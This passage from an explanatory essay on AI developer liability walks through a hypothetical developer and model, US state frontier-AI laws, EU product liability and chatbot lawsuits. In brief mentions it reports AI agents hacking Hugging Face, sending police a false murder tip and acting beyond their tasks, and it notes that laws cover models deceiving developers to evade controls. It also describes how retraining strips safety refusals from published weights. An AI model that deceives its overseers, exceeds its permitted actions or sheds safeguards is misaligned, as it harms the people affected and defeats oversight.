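**An ordinary user's crime.** A clerk at the water company asks Osier to write invoices for pump parts that nobody ordered, and steals the payments. Calder could foresee that some customers would commit fraud. But the request looks exactly like an honest one, and Calder could catch it only by checking every customer's invoices against records it doesn't have. Those checks would invade the privacy of thousands of honest businesses to stop a few thieves. The clerk is responsible for the theft. Calder didn't need to prevent it, but should close the account if someone reports it.

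**xAI left a predictable misuse open by default.** The company controlled the model, the editing feature and the account that published the images. It could foresee the misuse and could easily have prevented much of it. A rule against undressing real people in photographs would barely have affected honest users, and xAI could still have offered adult images of imaginary people. Happe and colleagues recommend what security engineers call fail-safe defaults, under which a system refuses a dangerous action unless someone with authority allows it. Grok allowed these edits by default until enough people complained.

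xAI therefore deserves substantial blame, alongside the users. Internal documents reportedly put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025, as Vergnolle notes, for a service with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year. The company's blame grew after the first complaints, because from then on it knew exactly what was happening.

Limiting the feature to paying users on 8 January greatly reduced the number of images, but customers could still pay to do it. Lawmakers and victims called the change "insulting", according to Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*. The rule of 14 January was much better, although a woman whose picture someone makes in the app suffers a similar wrong, and the harm doesn't depend on whether her country has banned it. In July the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court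 to make xAI build permanent safeguards, as Stanciuc (2026), in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making*, reports. (The next section covers the defence of misuse in lawsuits.)

**A model retrained by strangers.** Suppose Calder publishes the weights of a small version of Osier that refuses to attack pumps. Strangers retrain it for $300, the refusals disappear, and someone uses it to flood a town. Calder could have foreseen this, because people routinely strip the safeguards from published models. It no longer controlled the model at the time of the attack, but it had chosen to release it. Before the release, it could have tested the same retraining for a few thousand dollars and, on seeing the refusals disappear, removed the old control programs from the training data or kept the weights private. Calder shares responsibility for the flood with the people who caused it.

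Now suppose the strangers spend two years and $5 million teaching the model to design poisons, using data they collected themselves. Calder supplied only a general ability with language, which the strangers could have got from a dozen other models. Its only practical way to prevent the result was never to publish a model, so the responsibility belongs to the strangers. Most real cases fall between these two, and the developer's responsibility depends mainly on how much of the dangerous ability the model already had when the developer published the weights.

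The precaution must also work against the person it is meant to stop. Happe and colleagues mention that someone used an open-source program for running AI agents to hack Thailand's Ministry of Finance. Requiring a person to approve each attack would protect careful users from accidents, but a criminal would simply approve. So the program's makers would not deserve blame for leaving out that requirement, though they would for leaving out a safeguard that could have stopped the attack.

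## What does the law make developers answer for?

Deciding that Calder's executives deserve blame would not pay for the forty flooded houses or prevent another flood. Lawmakers deal with compensation and prevention separately. Safety statutes set out what developers must do before any harm occurs, and governments enforce them. Liability law lets injured people sue afterwards. A developer can obey every safety statute and still owe compensation, or break one without hurting anybody.

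### Duties before any harm

Three American states have passed similar laws for the largest AI developers. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, as the law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which uses the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

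The California law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same definition. The EU's AI Act covers many more developers.

| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty | Start |
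|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report on each new model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same | Same, plus registering with the state | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027 |
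| Illinois SB 315 | Same | Same as New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Same as New York | Same as New York | 1 January 2027; audits and some other duties from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | All developers of such models; stricter duties for "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Document the model and have a copyright policy; for systemic risk, also test it, reduce the risks and secure it | Without undue delay, for models with systemic risk | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |

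Suppose Calder used 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train Osier. None of the state laws would cover the model, however good it was at attacking pumps. The EU's AI Act would presume that it posed a systemic risk, because the Act's threshold is a tenth of the states'. The state laws wouldn't cover Marl's cheap imitation either. Lawmakers use computing power because a developer can measure it before anyone has tested the model, but it is only a rough guide to danger. California requires a state agency to review the definitions in its law every year, starting by January 2027.

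Under these laws, a developer's duties depend on its size, the computing power it used, and its control over training the model or putting it on the market, not on the credit it receives. A developer whose researchers win a Nobel Prize has the same duties as a little-known company of the same size would have for the same model.

### Enforcing a company's own promises

The state laws make companies publish safety frameworks, and the attorney general can sue a large developer for a penalty if it breaks its own framework. This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, which partly answers the complaint that nobody could hold companies to their word. But the developer still writes the framework, so it can promise very little and comply easily. It can also weaken the framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

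The state laws' penalties are small for companies of this size. Anthropic's revenue in 2026 was about $33 billion, or $1 million roughly every 16 minutes. The AI Act's maximum penalty for Anthropic would be almost $1 billion. Smaller frontier developers must also report serious incidents, but the state laws penalize only large ones for failing to report.

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an outside audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish the report, with permitted redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. This requirement is better than an invitation that a developer can withdraw. However,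 the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, not whether its models are safe, so Calder could pass even if its framework never mentioned pumps.

California and Illinois also protect whistleblowers who work on the most serious risks. A developer may not punish these employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the authorities or to a manager with power to act. In California, once an employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove with clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and send monthly updates to the employee who made the report.

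The Calder researcher who asked for more tests would probably have a job that qualifies for this protection, but would still need reasonable grounds to think the danger was catastrophic. The provisions probably wouldn't protect the contractors who rated Osier's repairs. They also don't cover someone who takes a warning straight to social media, as Jacob Coxon did after leaving Anthropic, though other laws may.

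### Incidents that nobody has to report

Calder would not have to report the flood under any of the state laws, even if Osier were large enough for them to apply. The laws define a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers must report actual harm on that scale. They must also report some smaller incidents, such as losing control of a model or having its parameters stolen, but only if somebody is hurt. The only other incidents they must report are those in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

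The same definitions left out OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called the omission a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the break-in (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property, so if Calder sold Osier in Europe, it would probably have to report the flood there.

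Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about its model's false murder tip nine days after finding it. If the state laws had covered the tip, that would have met California's deadline but missed New York's. None of the deadlines would have shortened the 72 days before Anthropic found the tip, because they start only when the developer learns of the incident.

Reporting to the state also doesn't warn the public. All three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws and plan to publish only anonymised yearly summaries. Confidentiality may make companies more willing to report, but a water company that uses Osier needs to hear about a dangerous fault the same day. The state can pass a report on to other agencies, and should when outsiders could still protect themselves.

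### What a flooded household must prove

The state laws give the households no right to sue for a violation. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, describes how SB 53 traded away liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. The households must therefore rely on older, more general law. Suppose Ada Finch, who owns one of the houses, has $100,000 in damage and sues Calder.

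Under *negligence*, Finch must prove that Calder owed her a duty of care, failed to meet it, and caused her loss as a result. She would do better to argue that Calder should have tested the repairs it was selling than to rely on the executives' refusal to allow three more weeks of testing. Those tests were about intruders, and if they would have missed Osier's tendency to raise pressure limits, refusing them did not cause the flood, however careless it was. To prove what a test of the repairs would have found, Finch would need Calder's internal records and probably an expert.

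Under *product liability*, Finch must prove that Osier was defective and that the defect caused her loss. In many American states, she would have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, such as one that required a second approval before changing a pressure limit. This is similar to proving carelessness. American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive settles that question by defining software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026, so if Calder had launched Osier in Europe in November, the older rules would still apply to a flood in January. Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, whether or not the manufacturer was careless.

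The directive also makes Finch's case easier to prove. A court can order Calder to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if Calder refuses. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, Finch only has to show that a defect, or its link to the flood, is likely, and Calder must then rebut the presumption. She can sue both Calder, which made a component, and Pumpwise, which made the finished product. But the water company couldn't recover the cost of its own pump under the directive, which doesn't cover property used only for business.

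Calder could argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, a defence that EU countries can restrict. The defence would probably fail here, since Calder could have found the defect by testing repairs.

Under *full strict liability*, Finch would need to prove only that Osier caused her loss. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, compares this to the rule many places apply to tiger owners, who must pay for any injury the tiger causes even if they took precautions. Nguyen and colleagues report that no American jurisdiction has enacted strict liability for AI products, so Finch would probably need a new law to make this claim.

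| What Finch must prove | Negligence | EU product liability | Full strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calder was careless | Yes | No | No |
| Osier was defective | No, though a defect helps her case | Yes, but a court may presume it | No |
| What caused the flood | Calder's carelessness | The defect | Osier's repair |
| Her loss | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Who pays when several parties are at fault?

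Suppose a jury finds Pumpwise 50% at fault, Calder 30% and the water company 20%, and Pumpwise goes bankrupt. If each defendant owes only its own share, Finch gets $50,000 of her $100,000. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full amount from Calder, which then has to try to recover the others' shares from them. This rule, which the European directive uses, protects the victim but also gives lawyers a reason to look for any small fault in the richest company.

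The mock-juror experiment by Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether jurors would do the same. Each participant judged two of four invented accidents, which involved a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted data. Participants first divided the fault among parties that included the AI system, then divided it again with the system left out. The researchers then explained how the law would turn fault into money. In the last round, an on-screen calculator showed the effect of every change.

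Some participants learned rules with a "cliff". Under joint and several liability, for example, raising a company's share of the fault from 0% to 1% can make it liable for nearly everything. Under contributory negligence, a victim who is 1% at fault gets nothing. Learning these rules rarely changed the verdicts. Participants who had learned one moved a share across the cliff in 10 of 258 cases, compared with 3 of 131 for those who hadn't. Across all the rules tested, the chance of a result that favoured the victim rose by an estimated 3.9 percentage points.

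Removing the AI system made a bigger difference, because part of its share often passed to the victim or the user. One participant gave the system 15% of the fault and later raised the victim's share from 10% to 25%. In a state that reduces compensation by the victim's share of the fault, the increase would cost someone with Finch's loss $15,000.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators should apply joint and several liability to companies and users who are careless with generative AI. Their results ease the worry that jurors would invent fault to make a rich defendant pay. But the participants worked alone, online, with no real victim in front of them, and jurors who deliberate together can make decisions that they wouldn't make alone. The proposal also wouldn't help a victim who has absorbed the AI system's share of the fault, and it could ruin a firm like Pumpwise for a small mistake.

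In discrimination cases involving certain automated decisions, a law Colorado passed in 2026 divides fault between developers and deployers according to how much each contributed.

### The chatbot lawsuits

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August for negligence and for selling a defective product. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death.

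OpenAI replied in November 2025 that Raine's misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to his death. It pointed out that its terms barred people under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred all users from bypassing its safeguards. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

In product liability, misuse is usually a good defence only if the manufacturer could not have foreseen it. OpenAI could easily foresee that teenagers would ignore its terms. It had also trained ChatGPT to respond to people who mention suicide, so it evidently expected some such people to use it. OpenAI's argument about causation is stronger. If Raine received that many warnings and was already in danger, a jury might doubt that a safer chatbot would have saved him. His parents can answer that telling someone to get help is a poor safeguard if the product then keeps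 helping with the plan.

Families also sued Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed in a case over the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer. Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology, agreed to settle with several families in January 2026. Those families avoided a long trial, but no jury in their cases decided whether the chatbot was defective.

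Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026). Disney has made an opening bid of $20 million for a licence to Character.AI's technology and is hiring much of the company's staff. Anyone with an unpaid claim now has to compete with the company's other creditors, but the technology will probably stay in use.

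Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to give chatbot companies a duty of care towards children and make them publish safety tests. No federal law specifically requires such tests today. These requirements would come too late for people with claims against Character.AI, but they could reveal problems before a company harms so many people that their claims bankrupt it.

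### Google's own words

In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for the AI-written summaries above its search results. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, reports that the court rejected Google's defence that users can check the answers themselves and know not to trust AI blindly. The court called the summaries "above all an expression of Google’s business activities."

American law protects internet companies from liability for what other people publish on their services. A search engine that lists someone else's page can use that protection. Schneier argues that an AI summary is different because Google's system rewrites the sources, much as a newspaper would. In 2024, Air Canada claimed that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own promises, but it lost and had to honour a discount the chatbot had offered.

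Schneier warns that the German ruling could be devastating for Google's summaries if it holds. With an error rate of about 10% and more than five trillion searches a year, he calculates 16,000 wrong summaries every second. The true number is lower because not every search produces a summary, and most errors harm nobody. Google can also see which topics are most dangerous. Its summary falsely identified the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac as a sex offender, and his lawsuit is continuing in Ontario. Google could stop summarising accusations of crime and still summarise recipes.

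The ruling concerns a company that both made the model and published its words. If Pumpwise's assistant had defamed somebody, the same reasoning would apply first to Pumpwise and have less bearing on Calder.

### When nobody makes a company respond

Most people harmed by AI never reach court. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied what happened after 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based mainly on news stories. The database's editors had tagged 163 reports, on 48 incidents, as responses from the companies involved. Richards and colleagues found that 97% of these reports did not meet the database's own definition of a response. Many recorded the reactions of victims, parents or legislators. Only five were official, proactive statements by a developer or deployer, and none explained what the company would do differently.

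Incidents did not seem more likely to draw a response when it was clear whom to blame. The same company had developed and deployed the system in almost 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a tagged response. Incidents in which neither the developer nor the deployer was known made up 9.4% of the total but 29% of those with a response, and most involved deepfakes. After students circulated fake nude images of girls at a New Jersey high school, for instance, parents organised, the police investigated and people demanded new laws.

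Companies may also treat organisations better than individuals, though the evidence is tentative. Microsoft answered the public outcry over Tay, a chatbot that posted racist messages, with a blog post, but when one of its products harmed an organisation, it opened an official investigation within a month.

The database can't show how companies respond in general, because it depends on what journalists cover and what volunteers submit, mostly in English. Companies may also have compensated people privately. Seven cases had a recorded response and involved a single company that had built and run a system that harmed its users. Officials held the company to account in three of them, sometimes under existing trade or data law. In the other four, the response was mostly insubstantial. Publicity alone seems to be a weak substitute for an enforceable law.

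### Should careful developers pay too?

Strict liability gained support in autumn 2026, after the summer's break-ins and the news that Anthropic's agents had tried to fill in visa applications and had sent the police a false murder tip. Kahn also cites an Axios report that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic had privately begun planning for the backlash after a major AI disaster.

The case for strict liability rests partly on incentives. Suppose Calder earns $300,000 a year selling Osier to water companies, and Osier causes an average of $400,000 a year in flood damage even after every reasonable precaution. Under negligence law, Calder owes nothing because it has been careful, so it keeps selling. Under strict liability, it would lose $100,000 a year and would have to find a better precaution, raise its prices or leave the market. Calder knows better than any court which of these would work.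 Strict liability would also compensate Finch without requiring her to prove what went wrong inside a model that its own makers don't fully understand.

But strict liability might drive a useful product off the market if Osier also prevents $500,000 a year in leaks and Calder can't charge anyone for that benefit. This is a good reason to subsidise such products or let their makers charge more, but a weaker reason to make Finch pay for everyone else's savings.

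*Open models* are a harder case, because a developer that publishes its model's parameters for free has no customers to share the cost of liability with and no way to withdraw a dangerous version. Kahn warns that strict liability could therefore hold back open-source AI. The EU's directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which protects volunteers. Extending the exemption to every large company that gives a model away would be unwise, because such a company usually expects to profit in some other way, and people harmed by the model are no better off because it was free.

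Kahn adds that the rule might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. If Calder had to pay for every mistake made with Pumpwise's assistant, it might prefer to sell pump maintenance itself so that it could control the settings. Water companies might get safer repairs, but they would have fewer suppliers to choose from. Making Pumpwise pay for the risks it added would give Calder less reason to enter that business.

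*Insurance* could spread the cost. In 1944 the Californian judge Roger Traynor used this as an argument for strict product liability, writing that a manufacturer can insure against the risk and distribute it "among the public as a cost of doing business". But insurers rely on accidents happening independently. Suppose 1,000 water companies each have a 1% yearly chance of a $5 million flood. An insurer covering them all would expect to pay $50 million a year. If the floods are independent, claims will exceed $90 million, or 18 floods, in fewer than one year in a hundred. If the floods all come from the same fault in Osier, the average stays the same, but claims will reach $5 billion in one year in a hundred. An insurer might refuse to cover that risk, or go bankrupt along with its customers.

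Some harms are too large for anyone to pay for. If Calder is worth $2 billion and has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion in damage, the expected damage is $500 million. But Calder can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is at most $20 million, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become disasters, so that developers pay for some of the risk while they still can. This might work if smaller accidents come first, but a developer whose first serious accident is a disaster would never have faced the penalty.

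On balance, strict liability is a good rule for ordinary physical harm and property damage from commercial models, though it can do much less about a catastrophe. Ordinary losses can ruin a household, but a developer or its insurer can pay them. The rule should cover faults that the developer built into the model, while negligence law deals with crimes that users chose to commit.

### Why liability can't replace regulation

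The AI critic Gary Marcus argues that liability cannot replace regulation, and the cases support him. The Raines sued after their son died. Character.AI went bankrupt with claims against it. A developer can also gamble that nobody will trace a harm back to its model, especially when each victim loses too little to hire a lawyer. A regulator can demand a test before anyone is hurt, and doesn't have to prove that skipping it caused a particular injury. Someone suing for negligence does have to prove that, so Calder might pay nothing for refusing the three weeks of tests.

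Regulation can't replace liability either. If California fined Calder $1 million, none of it would go to Finch. Regulators also have to know what to ask for, and nobody in government had thought about an old archive of pump programs. The threat of lawsuits gives a developer a reason to look for dangers that are missing from the official list.

Some proposals would limit developers' liability in exchange for disclosure. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February 2026, would have protected frontier developers from liability for "critical harms" that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A merely careless developer that met these conditions would have owed its victims nothing. That could be a fair exchange if the protocols had to meet a demanding public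 standard, but under the state laws passed so far, developers largely decide what their own protocols require.
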